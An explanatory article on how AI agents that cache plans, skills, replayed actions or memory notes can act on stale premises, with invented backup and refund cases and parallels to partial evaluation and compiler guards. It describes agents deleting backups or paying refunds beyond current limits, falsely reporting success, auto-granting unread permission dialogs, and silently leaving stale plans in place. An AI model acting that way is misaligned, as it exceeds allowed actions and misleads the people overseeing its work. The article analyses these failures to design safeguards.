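# Safety risks when AI agents reuse decisions they once reasoned through

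## What it means for an agent to cache a decision

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as software interfaces, files or a web browser, over several steps. A user gives it a goal. The model writes a command, a program runs the command, and the output comes back as text from which the model chooses its next command. *When to Intervene?* (2026), a study of how agents recover from their own errors, puts the loop in one line:

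$$a_{t+1} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid g, \tau_{\le t})$$

Here $g$ is the goal and $\tau_{\le t}$ is the record of everything the agent has reasoned, done and observed up to step $t$. The policy $\pi$ (in practice, the model) uses both to choose the next action, $a_{t+1}$.

A cached decision is the stored result of an earlier deliberation, which an agent reuses instead of deliberating again. Deliberation means working out what to do from current information, step by step, before acting. It takes time and money because every step is another call to a model, and by default nothing carries over to the next task. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reusable agent procedures, describes a coding agent that has fixed the same kind of bug a hundred times and treats the next one as new. Developers let agents cache decisions to avoid this repeated work, and the savings measured in benchmarks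 are large enough to explain why.

Caching replaces $\pi$ in the formula with a lookup. The software matches the task to an earlier one and fetches what worked then. The lookup depends mainly on $g$, or on a keyword taken from $g$, and leaves out most of $\tau$, which contains the agent's observations of the current state of the world.

### An invented example

In a made-up case, a small company keeps nightly backups on a disk in its office and a second copy of each on a rented server. The office disk fills up, and an agent has to make room. It finds that backups more than thirty days old take up most of the disk. It compares the file lists on the disk and the server and sees that every old backup is on the server too. The company's rules require it to keep a year of backups but don't specify where. The agent concludes that it can delete the old backups from the office disk without losing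 anything, so it deletes them. Then it stores a routine for next time: when the backup disk is more than 80% full, delete all backups on it that are older than thirty days.

That decision was correct, and the routine accurately records what the agent did. But it doesn't record that the agent's reasoning assumed a copy of each file exists somewhere the delete command cannot reach.

Four months later the company stops renting the server, and an employee moves the second copies into a new folder on the office disk. The disk is now fuller, so the routine runs sooner. It deletes every backup older than thirty days, in both folders. The command succeeds, and the agent correctly reports that it has freed space. It does the same the next month. Nobody notices that the older backups are gone until someone needs a file from the spring.

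A cached decision can lose its premise even when nobody has been careless. *Agentic Plan Caching* (Zhang, Wornow and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that stores plans from finished tasks in two steps. A rule-based filter keeps the critical parts of the log and discards details such as long reasoning. A small language model then removes names and numbers so that the plan fits other tasks. Both steps are sensible for a system meant to save money. In the backup case, though, the first step could remove "because the rented server holds a copy", and the second would remove any mention of which server.

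### Stale decisions and silent changes

A cached decision is stale if it was right when stored but is wrong now because something it relied on has changed. The word comes from web caching, where browsers and servers keep copies of pages to avoid fetching them again. *HTTP Caching*, the standard by Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, defines a stored response as stale once its age exceeds a time limit, whether or not the page has changed. Agents' decisions have no such time limit. The backup routine could have stayed right for years if the second copy had stayed where it was, but it became wrong when somebody moved that copy.

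Two other terms are modeled on the same standard. A guard is a test that runs before the agent uses a cached decision, to confirm that what the decision relied on still holds. Invalidation means withdrawing a cached decision from use because it is stale or may be. A web cache must also forward any request that could change something on the server, such as a deletion, and get a response before answering it. Agents mostly lack such a rule. A server can also forbid caches from reusing a stale response without a fresh check, an option Fielding and colleagues reserve for dangers like "a silently unexecuted financial transaction". An agent's cached decision is very often an action that changes something, and web caches are strictest about such actions.

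Guards are harder to write than they look, because the writer has to understand the premise behind the decision. A guard that checks whether the rented server still responds would block the backup routine after a harmless move to another provider. A guard that checks whether a second copy exists would let the routine run even though that copy is on the same disk. The right test is whether each file about to be deleted has a copy on a different disk.

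A stale decision differs from one that was wrong from the start. If the agent had misread the file list and the rented server had never held the old backups, the routine would have been wrong when the agent stored it. The same files would have been lost, but the remedy would be different. A careful test at the time of storing can catch a decision that is already wrong, but not one that will go stale, because that decision is still correct when tested. A system can also make a matching error by retrieving a sound decision for a task it never fitted, such as applying the backup routine to a disk of customer records.

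A silent change is a change in a tool, fact or rule that produces no error when the agent tries the old usage. By contrast, if the routine had referred to the old backup folder by name and the employee had renamed it, the delete command would have failed with an error, and the agent would have had a reason to deliberate again. In an example of a silent change from *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a calendar service renames the field for participants from "attendees" to "guests". An agent that has used the service before still writes "attendees", and the service ignores the unknown field and creates the meeting without inviting anyone.

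Software can also fail silently in ways other than ignoring a field. *SilentProbe* (2026), which tests commercial interfaces that agents use as tools, distinguishes an honest error, where the interface rejects a bad value, from three silent outcomes. In a silent drop, the result is the same as if the caller had left the value out. In a silent coercion, the interface reads the value as something else. In a silent empty, the interface returns nothing, although a valid value would have returned results.

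### Where the decision is stored

How easily people can find and withdraw a stale decision depends a good deal on its form. The forms below run roughly from easiest to hardest, though a badly kept example of an early form can be harder to deal with than a well-kept example of a later one.

The simplest form is a stored answer. The system keeps pairs of questions and answers, and returns the old answer when a new question is similar enough. Anyone can read the pair, and deleting it removes the decision. (Model software also keeps a "key-value cache", the lowest level of caching that *AgenticCache* (2026) lists. It holds intermediate calculations for text the model has already processed. The model still works out its reply, so no decision is in storage.)

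A plan template keeps the steps and leaves blanks for the particulars. In Zhang and colleagues' system, a small model reduces a request to a keyword such as "mean calculation". It then looks for an exact match in the plan cache, which stores plans from finished tasks, and adapts the plan it finds. A person can read a template, but judging it takes more work because the fault may lie in a missing reason or in what a model later puts in the blanks.

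A recorded action sequence stores the clicks, keystrokes or software calls themselves, and the system replays them. *Get Experience from Practice* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes AgentRR, which records a run, summarises it and replays it on similar tasks. A recording may be as bare as a click at a certain point on the screen, with nothing to show what the click was for. AgentRR therefore attaches guards to each recording, which are check functions that test things like the state of the system before a step. Stagehand, a browser-automation tool, has a simpler guard. According to Browserbase's documentation, it replays a recorded action without the model and calls the model again if the page has changed or the recorded element is missing. This protects against changes to the page, but if the page looks the same and the rule behind it has changed, the replay goes ahead.

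A skill is a reusable procedure, written as text or code, that an agent can retrieve and run, and a collection of skills is a skill library. Jiang and colleagues define a skill as $S = (C, \pi, T, R)$: a condition $C$ for when it applies, the procedure $\pi$, a rule $T$ for when it has finished, and an interface $R$ through which agents or other skills call it. The premise about the second copy belongs in $C$, but it may not be written there. People can read a skill, but it is harder to withdraw when other skills call it or other users have copies. Reading a skill also has limits, because nobody can fully verify one before running it, as Badhe, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills*.

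Memory notes are text that an agent writes to a file and reads in later sessions. Anthropic documents a tool of this kind for its Claude models, in which the model checks a directory of notes before it starts a task. Notes are easier to read than code, but they come this far down because they usually have no $C$. The note "Old backups on the office disk are safe to delete" looks like a fact, can affect any task that uses the disk, and doesn't show that it was the conclusion of an argument. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes an audit log, a return to earlier versions and redaction, so the note itself can be removed. It is harder to undo what the agent has already built on it. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn in *Always-On Agents* that deleting a record from the main store can leave its content in summaries made from it. Correcting the note may not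 be enough either, since *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (2026) describes agents that have the updated fact but still act on a plan derived from the old one.

The last place to cache a decision is in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers can put a decision there by distillation, which trains a model to directly give answers that it or another model first reached by longer reasoning. The decision then has no separate entry that people can read or delete. According to Li (2026), in *Dynamic Agent Skills*, people can examine a skill stored this way only by watching how the model behaves, and can change it only by more training. Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Remember*, compare stores outside the model with memory inside it and rate memory inside the model weakest for audit and deletion.

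### From forming to retirement

Surveys cut the life of a skill into seven, eight or nine stages. Five matter most for safety: forming, trust, reuse, monitoring and retirement.

The agent first reasons its way to a decision that succeeds, and the storage software then determines how much of that reasoning is kept. The decision must next pass a check, which Li uses to distinguish a candidate from an admitted skill. The check may be a unit test, a rating from another model, or only the fact that the procedure worked once. In each case, it covers only the conditions at the time.

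An agent reuses a decision when a new task resembles the old one, but similar tasks can arise under different conditions. For example, two requests to free up disk space can be worded identically even if the second copy of the data has moved in between. Success also builds confidence that may be unwarranted, because fifty successful runs are good evidence only that the routine works under the conditions of those runs.

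Monitoring compares outcomes with what should have happened, so its usefulness depends heavily on which outcome somebody chose to watch. In the backup case the obvious measure is free space, which looks excellent throughout. Retirement is the stage at which a stored decision is invalidated, and nothing in the stored text prompts it. Li notes that a skill can remain syntactically valid (it still runs as written) after it has become wrong in operation. Ding and colleagues found almost no systems that retest a stored procedure when they reuse it.

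### Why this is a safety matter

A cleanup script written by a person can go stale in the same way. Agents make the problem worse partly because they write many such routines themselves, often without anyone reading them. Four features turn this maintenance nuisance into a safety risk.

The failure is silent. No alarm sounds when the last copy of a file goes, so the usual trigger for human attention is missing.

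The agent also reports success. In Xu and colleagues' calendar case, it tells the user that it has scheduled the event. This is worse than no report because it discourages the user, the only person who might have checked, from checking.

A permission or constraint may have lapsed in the meantime. Ding and colleagues mention stored credentials that still open an account long after the user meant the access to end. In the backup case, suppose nobody moves the second copies, but a court orders the company to preserve every copy of its records. The routine is the same, but each deletion is now forbidden. The agent does something it is not allowed to do without ever deciding to.

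A stale routine repeats its error at every use, in every agent that shares the library, whereas a mistake in fresh reasoning harms one task and may well not recur. If a deletion routine runs weekly and the error takes six months to discover, a single missing premise will have caused about twenty-six bad deletions.

Several kinds of evidence bear on how often this happens and what helps. Benchmarks of caching systems are good evidence of the savings from reuse, but poor evidence about staleness because the tools mostly stay fixed. Mathematical theory can establish when skipping a deliberation is safe and how fast anyone could detect a change, given assumptions that real agents may not meet. Simulations let researchers set the rate of change, though in environments much simpler than an office network. Experiments on habit in animals and people provide well-tested ways to distinguish automatic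 responses from considered ones, although similar behaviour in agents may have a different cause. The most direct evidence of cause comes from experiments that let an agent learn a tool or rule and then change that tool or rule. Field measurements and incident reports show what happens outside the laboratory but can seldom isolate the cause. Trials of remedies show what a safeguard catches and what drawbacks it has on the tasks its designers chose.

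## Benchmarks of what plan caches and skill libraries save

An agent spends most of its running time waiting for its model. In *AgenticCache*, planning calls to the model took more than 70% of the runtime for simulated household robots. *SkillDroid* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found a share of 75–94% on OSWorld, a test of computer-using agents. Reusing a decision reduces both the wait and the cost of model calls.

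The better argument for reuse is reliability. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete a twenty-step task without a mistake about 67% of the time, and a user who repeats the request may hit a different mistake on each try. Replaying a run that worked avoids these mistakes as long as nothing relevant has changed. People can also read a stored procedure, test it on a copy of the data and approve it before it runs, which they can't do with reasoning that hasn't happened yet. On these grounds, someone who worries about unpredictable agents should want more caching.

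The skill library goes back to Voyager, a 2023 agent that played Minecraft. Chen and colleagues report that it kept a growing collection of verified JavaScript functions and retrieved them by similarity of meaning. They add that Minecraft suits this method because an action there always has the same effect. The effects of actions on phones and in office software are less predictable.

### Storing the steps and looking up the facts again

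Zhang and colleagues split the agent's work between a planner, which decides what to ask for, and an actor, a small model that has the documents and answers the planner's requests. One of their examples is a question about the retailer Costco's working capital ratio in 2019 (current assets divided by current liabilities).

1. A cheap model, GPT-4o-mini, reduces the question to the keyword "working capital ratio".
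2. The plan cache has no match, so a large planner, GPT-4o, works out which two figures it needs. The actor finds them ($23,485 million and $23,237 million) and the planner divides them to get 1.01.
3. The software filters the log and stores a template: get the two totals, then divide.
4. A later question asks for Best Buy's ratio in 2021. The keyword matches, so a small planner, Llama-3.1-8B, fits the template to the new company. The actor reads Best Buy's accounts, and the answer is 1.19.

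The prompt for the last step requires the small planner to put "N/A" in the "reasoning" field of its reply, so the planner no longer deliberates at that step.

On average, the cache cut costs by 50.31% and kept 96.61% of the accuracy achieved when the large model did all the planning. The table shows Zhang and colleagues' results by workload and includes the small planner without templates for comparison.

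| Workload | Large planner only | With plan cache | Small planner only |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinanceBench (company accounts) | $4.03, 91.0% | $1.86, 85.5% | $0.21, 54.0% |
| TabMWP (sums from tables) | $3.35, 83.0% | $2.03, 82.0% | $0.19, 55.5% |
| QASPER (questions on papers) | $2.14, 58.0% | $0.78, 57.0% | $0.21, 53.0% |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | $1.14, 64.5% | $0.85, 61.3% | $0.65, 48.4% |
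| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | $1.34, 61.3% | $0.81, 58.1% | $0.60, 48.4% |
| GAIA (research with tools) | $69.02, 37.6% | $16.27, 37.0% | $3.16, 19.4% |

These are good results. The gap between the last two columns suggests that using a cheaper model doesn't account for all of the saving, since the small planner does much worse on most workloads without the large one's help. The speed figure comes from a narrower test of 100 FinanceBench questions, 46 of which matched a plan in the cache. Total time fell by 27.28%, from 1,959 to 1,425 seconds.

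Accuracy on FinanceBench fell by 5.5 points, and reuse may have contributed. Zhang and colleagues report similar accuracy whether or not the cache held a plan. But when they varied the size of the cache, accuracy was 92% with room for one plan (2% of questions matched a cached plan) and 85.5% with room for a hundred (46% did). With 200 questions, that drop is slightly larger than chance would usually produce. When they loosened the matching to accept keywords that were only 60% similar, matches rose to 64% and the cost halved again, but accuracy fell to 77%. The extra errors probably came from matching questions to the wrong plans.

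These tests also can't show that the published algorithm never revises a template once it is cached. The software writes a template only when a keyword is missing from the cache, and a successful match leaves the cache unchanged. When the cache fills up, the software discards the plan that has gone unused longest, so a template in daily use is discarded last, however old it is.

Phone assistants can also reuse plans. *A Plan Reuse Mechanism for LLM-Driven Agent* (Li, Wu and Tan, 2025) describes AgentReuse, which removes the date and cities from a request such as "Book a ticket from Hefei to Beijing for the day after tomorrow" and compares the rest with earlier requests of the same broad type. If the similarity score is at least 0.75, it runs the old plan with the new details. Matching takes about 23 milliseconds, while GPT-4 takes an average of 31.8 seconds to write a plan.

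Li and colleagues tested whether reused plans worked by running twenty requests five times each, both with reuse and with fresh planning. The two responses agreed in 93 of the 100 trials. They calculated rather than measured their headline figure, a 93.12% cut in latency. It excludes the time needed to carry out the plan and relies on a test set in which 2,464 of 2,644 requests could reuse an earlier plan. They also estimate that only about 30% of requests to such assistants are identical or similar to others. At that rate, reuse would save roughly 30% of planning time, which is still useful.

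Li and colleagues store plans instead of answers because details such as flight times change. Zhang and colleagues' actor likewise reads the accounts again each time. This protects against outdated information, but only for facts that the plan looks up. If an employer starts requiring approval for flights, an older cached booking plan will still fetch current prices correctly but will have no step for requesting approval.

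### Replaying recorded actions

Some systems repeat a task without calling the model at all. hypermodern-dev's *Muscle Memory* documents muscle-mem, a Python library from May 2025 that records an agent's tool calls and replays them when the same task comes up again. Its stated aim is to avoid using a model for work that "could have just been a script".

The library uses guards, which it calls Checks, to determine whether a recording may run. A developer writes each Check as two functions: "capture" collects chosen features of the environment, and "compare" tests whether the features at the time of recording are close enough to the present ones. A Check can run before or after a tool call, and if the library finds no valid recording, it passes the task to the agent. The example in the documentation rejects any recording more than one second old.

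hypermodern-dev gives no benchmark figures, and a general one would mean little, because the safety of the method depends on what each developer thinks to capture. A Check can miss the premise just as a guard for the backup routine can.

SkillDroid, which Chen and colleagues built for Android phones, generates its guards automatically. The model does a task once, step by step, and a separate checker confirms from the phone's state that the task is complete. The software then compiles the run into a skill. It replaces details such as an alarm time with blanks, and for every tap it stores a description of the button and a fingerprint of the expected screen. On later requests it replays the taps, ideally without calling the model.

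To find a button again, it scores each element $e$ on the screen against the stored description $\ell$:

$$\text{score}(e,\ell)=\frac{\sum_{f\in F(\ell)} w_f\,\mathbb{1}[e\text{ matches }\ell\text{ on }f]}{\sum_{f\in F(\ell)} w_f}$$

$F(\ell)$ is the set of recorded features, $w_f$ is the weight of feature $f$, and the bracketed term is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The developer's internal name for the button has a weight of 0.40, its visible text 0.20 and its description 0.15. Three structural features share the remaining 0.25. A button normally needs a score of 0.5, but 0.3 is enough if the screen has shifted slightly. A button whose recorded features all still match scores 1, even if it now does something else.

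If an unexpected dialog appears during a replay, SkillDroid tries to clear it by tapping a button such as "Allow", "OK" or "Skip". If a different app is open, it stops the replay and returns to the model. The dialog rule makes replay more robust, but it is also rather alarming, because SkillDroid can grant a new permission request that no model or person has read. That request may be the only visible sign that an app has changed what it does with someone's data.

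SkillDroid's results are the best evidence here for the reliability argument. Over 150 rounds of fifteen task types, it succeeded 85.3% of the time, 23 percentage points more than an agent with no memory, and made 49% fewer model calls. As the wording of requests grew more varied, the success rate of the agent without memory fell from 80% to 44%, while SkillDroid's rose from 87% to 91%. All 79 rounds that ran by replay succeeded, and they ran 2.4 times as fast.

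That perfect record is partly due to selection, because replay starts only when a request fully matches a skill, and unfamiliar requests go to the model. The rule for retiring skills also has a gap. Chen and colleagues' software recompiles a skill when more than half of its replays fail, but it detects failure mainly from screens that don't match, so it may never count a replay as failed if every tap lands but the outcome is wrong.

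### Predicting the next plan from the last one

*AgenticCache* stores a smaller decision, namely which plan usually follows the one just finished. Its simulated robots carry objects, cook and assemble puzzles together, and their routines are quite regular. After "go grasp target", for instance, the next plan is "put into container" 59.7% of the time.

Following these patterns blindly works badly, because another robot may have picked up the object in the meantime. On the transport task, a cache with no updating or correction succeeded only 24% of the time on average, while the complete system reached 70.7%. In the main experiment, robots that planned afresh at every step succeeded between 72% and 90% of the time on that task, depending on the model.

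The complete system runs a cache and a model side by side. Each cache entry records a transition from plan $P_i$ to plan $P_j$, along with the conditions under which it has occurred, such as how many objects the robot was holding. The software discards entries whose conditions don't fit the present state and picks the one with the highest score:

$$S(P_i \to P_j) = C(P_i \to P_j)\cdot\frac{N^{\text{conf}}(P_j)}{N^{\text{cand}}(P_j)}$$

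$C$ counts how often $P_j$ has followed $P_i$. The fraction is the number of times the model has confirmed $P_j$ divided by the number of times $P_j$ has been a candidate. A transition therefore needs both a high count and a high confirmation rate.

The robot starts on the chosen plan at once, while the model evaluates the situation in the background and returns its answer some steps later. If the answer matches what the robot did, the software raises the counts. If it differs, the software lowers the count of the mistaken transition, adds the model's choice and interrupts the robot to replace its plan. Plan replacement raised success by 35% on average, compared with 12% for cache updates alone, which only correct later decisions.

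Across twelve combinations of model and task, the system described in *AgenticCache* cut latency by 65% and the amount of text processed by 50%, and raised success by an average of 22 percentage points. Nearly nine tenths of the gain in success came from three combinations in which fresh planning had succeeded 25% of the time or less. The other nine gained about four points on average. The cache also started out with transitions from successful runs by GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, so the weaker models had some help. When the cache started empty, the weakest model's success rate on long tasks still rose from 42.8% to 62.8%, while GPT-5's fell from 82.2% to 80.6%. The paper gives stale transitions as one likely reason for the drop.

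This is the only benchmark in the group where cached decisions routinely go stale during the test. The remedy works because mistakes in these tasks are easy to undo, so a robot that heads for the wrong room can turn around when the correction comes. A correction is much less useful when it arrives several steps after a payment or a deletion.

### Whether agents repair bad skills

In principle, an agent could maintain its own skill library by rewriting any skill that fails. *SKILLFLOW* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on this, using 166 office-type tasks in twenty families. Tasks in a family share a workflow but differ in subject and detail. An agent starts each family with an empty library. After every task, it gets a description of what was missing or wrong in its work and can then add, revise or delete skills before the next task.

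Six models did better with a library than without, four did worse and one stayed the same. Several of these changes are tiny, since 0.6 points is a single task, but the larger ones go in both directions. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 62.65% to 71.08%. GPT 5.3 Codex fell from 52.41% to 46.39% even though it consulted its skills in 85% of tasks, more than any other model, so frequent use evidently doesn't show that a library is good.

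Zhao and colleagues found that once an agent had stored an incorrect skill, later tasks often inherited the same flaw. Nearly all the models could write skills, but they differed in whether they could recognise a bad one, fix it and do better afterwards. Opus 4.6 came closest to doing this consistently, and newer models may well be better at it. But the agents had unusually good conditions for repair, because they received feedback after each task on what they had got wrong, whereas a user of the calendar service that silently drops guests gets no such report.

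The faulty skills in this test were also wrong from the start, so the test is only indirect evidence about stale skills. But if models struggle to repair a skill right after receiving a list of its failures, they will probably do no better with one that worked fifty times and then became wrong without any obvious sign.

Some designs discourage agents from repairing saved plans during a task. The prompt for a phone agent in *Reflect, Revise, Reuse* (2026) includes the line "If the plan is wrong or stale, silently follow your better judgment" and an instruction to avoid the tools for updating skills unless absolutely necessary. This is sensible advice for finishing the current task, but an agent that follows it can notice a stale plan, work around it and leave it in place for the next run.

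In both this benchmark and the one for plan templates, agents did better with short procedures than with full records of earlier work. When Zhao and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the full record of its earlier work instead of a skill library, it completed only about half the tasks, fewer than with no history at all. When Zhang and colleagues used whole logs instead of templates, accuracy on FinanceBench was 72% rather than 85.5%. Developers therefore have good reason to discard the records, but they may also lose any premise that a later guard would need to test.

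### What a fixed environment leaves out

Most of these benchmarks test agents in conditions that don't change. Costco's 2019 accounts will always contain the same two totals, and the formula for the ratio doesn't change between questions. Zhao and colleagues' tasks run in sealed software containers, so nobody can alter a tool halfway through a family of tasks. The tests on phones and robots do include disturbances, but their safeguards are designed to detect changes that are visible on a screen or in a scene. None of the benchmarks is designed to measure the damage caused by silently changing a rule or a tool.

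On a benchmark with a fixed environment, a guard that checks cached plans can only make a system perform worse than one without it, because the guard adds overhead, sometimes blocks a sound plan, and has no stale plans to catch. A developer who tunes a cache on such a benchmark will tend to remove the checks.

The savings can also be small compared with the cost of a harmful action. On FinanceBench, plan caching saved $2.17 over 200 questions, or about one cent each. If it saved the same amount per run on a routine that deletes files, and one wrong deletion by an outdated routine did $100 of damage, that deletion would cancel the savings from about 9,000 good runs. Reuse would save money only if such deletions happened less than about once in 9,000 runs, and nobody can estimate that rate from tests in which the tools and rules stay the same.

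## Partial evaluation as a theory of cached decisions

Partial evaluation turns a general program into a faster one by fixing some of its inputs in advance. The theory gives an exact condition for when the faster program is correct, and that condition also shows what has gone wrong when a cached decision becomes stale.

Jones, Gomard and Sestoft (1993), in *Partial Evaluation and Automatic Program Generation*, start from a program with two inputs. Normally a user supplies both and gets a result. A partial evaluator instead takes the program and the first input and produces a new program, which needs only the second. They call this new program the residual program. The input fixed in advance is static, and the one that arrives later is dynamic. If $q$ is the program, $s$ the static input and $d$ the dynamic one, the condition, as Yallop (2025) writes it in lecture slides on the subject, is

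$$PE(q,s)=q_s \quad\text{such that}\quad q_s(d)\equiv q(s,d)$$

This has to hold for every possible $d$. It makes no promise about any other value of $s$.

### A power function and a refund procedure

The usual teaching example, which appears in the lecture slides *Staged Computation* (2000), raises a number $x$ to the power $n$:

$$\text{power}(x,n)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } n=0\\ x\cdot\text{power}(x,n-1) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

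Fix $n$ at 3 and leave $x$ open. The partial evaluator can now do all the work that depends on $n$ alone:

$$\text{power}(x,3)=x\cdot\text{power}(x,2)=x\cdot x\cdot\text{power}(x,1)=x\cdot x\cdot x\cdot\text{power}(x,0)=x\cdot x\cdot x$$

The residual program is $\text{cube}(x)=x\cdot x\cdot x$. For each $x$, the general program tests four times whether $n$ is zero, subtracts three times and multiplies three times, while the residual program just multiplies twice.

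If somebody later needs fourth powers but still calls cube, cube(2) returns 8 instead of 16. No error message appears, because cube does not take $n$ as an input and 8 is the correct value of power(2, 3).

Suppose a shop's agent handles refunds with a general procedure, refund(amount, limit), which pays the refund if the amount is within the limit and otherwise passes the request to a manager. The limit is $100, but the agent has to find it in the shop's policy each time, so the shop specialises the procedure to that limit. The specialised version, refund₁₀₀(amount), pays refunds up to $100 and sends larger requests to a manager. It gives the same result as refund(amount, 100) for every amount.

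In June the shop lowers the limit to $50. The specialised program still satisfies its equation, but the shop now needs refund(amount, 50), which gives different results for amounts above $50 and up to $100. A customer who asks for $80 gets it without a manager seeing the request. If 5% of refunds fall in that range, the routine is still right 95% of the time, which makes the fault hard to notice. If the shop had instead raised the limit to $200, the old routine would have sent some refunds to a manager unnecessarily, which is a nuisance but much safer.

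So a stale decision is a specialised program whose supposedly static input has changed. In symbols, if the input has moved from $s$ to $s'$, the program is wrong for any $d$ where

$$q_s(d)\neq q(s',d)$$

Testing the routine against the old limit will never reveal this. Somebody has to look at the limit again.

The problem gets worse when specialisation removes a whole branch. Suppose the shop's most expensive product costs $90, and the shop treats its price list as static too. No refund can then exceed $100, so a partial evaluator can delete both the comparison and the step involving the manager, leaving only "pay the refund". In June, an employee who searches the shop's routines for the number 100 won't find this one. The backup routine had lost its premise in the same way, since nothing in it mentioned a second copy.

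A University of Texas course page, *Partial Evaluation*, attributes the gain in speed to a tighter binding between a program and the environment it runs in. That binding also causes staleness, so even the best specialiser will not prevent it.

### Deciding what counts as fixed

Binding-time analysis divides a program's inputs and expressions into static and dynamic ones. According to the *Tutorial on Online Partial Evaluation*, an offline evaluator does this before specialising the program, while an online evaluator classifies them during specialisation, using the values it has at that point. The division must also be congruent, which the lecture notes *Partial Evaluation, Part 2* define as nothing static depending on anything dynamic. If a refund limit depends on a customer's membership level, and the level arrives with the request, the limit is dynamic however rarely it changes.

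A partial evaluator must leave some operations until run time, even when their outcome is already known. In the tutorial's example, it can determine that a branch will divide by zero, but it must not raise the error while specialising. It has to leave the error in the residual code, so that it occurs only if a run reaches that branch. Approvals need similar treatment. If a manager approved a $150 refund during the agent's first run, that approval applied to one customer. A skill that stores "approved" as a fact reuses that approval in later runs, although the check should happen every time.

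A language model that writes a skill also divides its inputs into fixed and variable ones, usually without recording how. The log of one refund contains an amount, a limit, an order number, a login token and perhaps a manager's name, all as plain text. The model replaces some of these with blanks and keeps the rest. Nothing in the finished skill shows which of the kept values could be different for another refund.

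*TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) makes the division explicit. It compiles logs of repeated tasks into workflows and labels each value as a constant, a user input, a copy of an earlier tool's output, a fixed transformation, or something the model must decide at run time. For example, an account's credentials can be constants, but the token that a login returns may expire, so the workflow has to take it from the login step.

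Their definition of a constant is weaker than "static", though. A value qualifies if it stayed the same across the recorded runs and didn't come from the user's request. A refund limit that was $100 in every recorded run qualifies, as would any policy that changes once a year. El Yadouni and Li also specify a stronger option, in which the compiler looks up constants once and forbids the workflow to use the lookup tools again. If a tool rejects a stored value, the workflow must escalate. Escalation would help with an account number that no longer exists, but no payment service will reject an $80 refund because the shop's policy has changed. They report no results for this option.

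*How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when a model guesses the division. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compiled written skills into programs before seeing any run of the task. Of the 84 tasks that finished in time, 32 had a program that failed visibly, and the model recovered by following the original skill. On 10 others, the program returned a wrong answer without an error, and nine of those scored zero. About a quarter of the failures were therefore silent, even though nothing had changed in the experiment.

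Their own system, SkillCache, compiles a skill only after one complete run. Repeating the same request then took 81% fewer tokens (the units of text that models process) with Sonnet and 74% fewer with Claude Opus 4.8, at about the same score. But three of the Sonnet programs contained a hard-coded value that should have come from the request, and they gave wrong answers when Ni and colleagues changed that value in the request. SkillCache had replayed the programs before accepting them, but only with the original request's values, for which the hard-coded value is correct. The replay therefore tests the equation at the start of this section for only one $d$, although the equation has to hold for all of them.

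The refund routine could include a short record of where its limit came from, such as "limit = $100, from the refund policy, read on 3 March". An employee who edits the policy could then search for routines that depend on it, and the agent could compare the recorded limit with the current one before paying a refund.

### Guards and deoptimisation in compilers

Just-in-time compilers deliberately rely on assumptions that may turn out false. A program starts in an interpreter, which is slow but handles every case. While the program runs, the system counts which parts run most often and compiles those into faster code, based partly on the program's behavior so far.

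*Understanding and Finding JIT Compiler Performance Bugs* (Yi, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser. In JavaScript the plus sign can add numbers or join pieces of text, so general code has to check which kind of input it has. The example program calls add(a, b) 100,000 times with small whole numbers, and V8 compiles a version that handles only those, with a guard in front of it. The program then calls add("Hello ", "world"), and the guard fails. V8 deoptimises, which means it rebuilds the state the slower code would have had at that point, discards the optimised state and continues in the slower code. It still joins the two words correctly, after a short delay.

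The savings can be large. Flückiger, Scherer and colleagues (2018), in *Correctness of Speculative Optimizations with Dynamic Deoptimization*, cite a short JavaScript loop that takes 210 machine instructions each time through in its general form, but 13 if the compiler can assume the values are whole numbers.

A system can also avoid testing an assumption at each use. Most Java systems assume that nothing has overridden (replaced) certain methods, and compile direct calls to them. The system checks each class, or unit of code, as the program loads it, and if the class overrides one of those methods, the system invalidates the code that relied on the assumption. This works because all new classes pass through a loader that the system controls. A shop's refund policy, by contrast, might be a page that anyone in the office can edit, with no link to the routines that depend on it. Unless somebody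 builds that link, the agent has to check the policy each time it uses one of those routines.

Yi and colleagues set out when compiling pays. If $T_i$ is the time for one run in the interpreter, $T_c$ the time for one compiled run, $N$ the expected number of future runs and $C$ the cost of compiling, then compiling is worthwhile when

$$(T_i-T_c)\times N>C$$

Agents meet this condition very easily. Ni and colleagues found that SkillCache recovered its compilation cost after an average of 1.1 reuses with Sonnet and 1.5 with Opus. On cost alone, a developer would cache almost anything likely to come up a few more times.

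A separate inequality covers the assumption. Let $p$ be the probability that it holds, $G$ the time saved when it does, and $D$ the time lost to deoptimisation when it doesn't. Relying on it pays if

$$p\times G>(1-p)\times D$$

A false assumption costs only time here, because the guard is supposed to catch every failure. Agents need another term. If the guard misses a fraction $m$ of failures and each miss does harm $H$, the condition becomes

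$$p\times G>(1-p)\times\big[(1-m)\times D+m\times H\big]$$

As a made-up example, suppose that reuse saves one cent, the assumption holds 99% of the time, a return to deliberation wastes two cents, and a wrong refund costs $50. If the guard catches every failure, the expected gain is 0.99 cents and the expected loss is 0.02 cents, so reuse is clearly worthwhile. But reuse loses money on average unless the guard catches a little over 98% of failures.

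### What an agent would need

Flückiger and colleagues make assumptions part of the program. In their model language, an "assume" instruction lists the conditions on which the fast code depends, the place in the general code to return to, and the values needed there. In one example, the optimiser has removed a variable that held the number 32, and the instruction stores the 32 so that the general code can use it. Flückiger and colleagues also require that returning to the general code be correct even when the assumption still holds. A compiler can then add guards freely, since an unnecessary one wastes time without changing the answer.

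Above all, an agent needs that list of assumptions, with a quick test for each. For the refund routine, the list would include the limit and the page that states it. If the routine no longer has the manager branch, the list would also include the highest price in the catalogue. The list is probably easiest to write just after the original deliberation, while the reasons are still in the log.

The agent also needs a general procedure to return to when a guard fails, and that procedure has to read the current limit. If the procedure is an instruction sheet with "$100" written in it, the agent will repeat the same stale decision.

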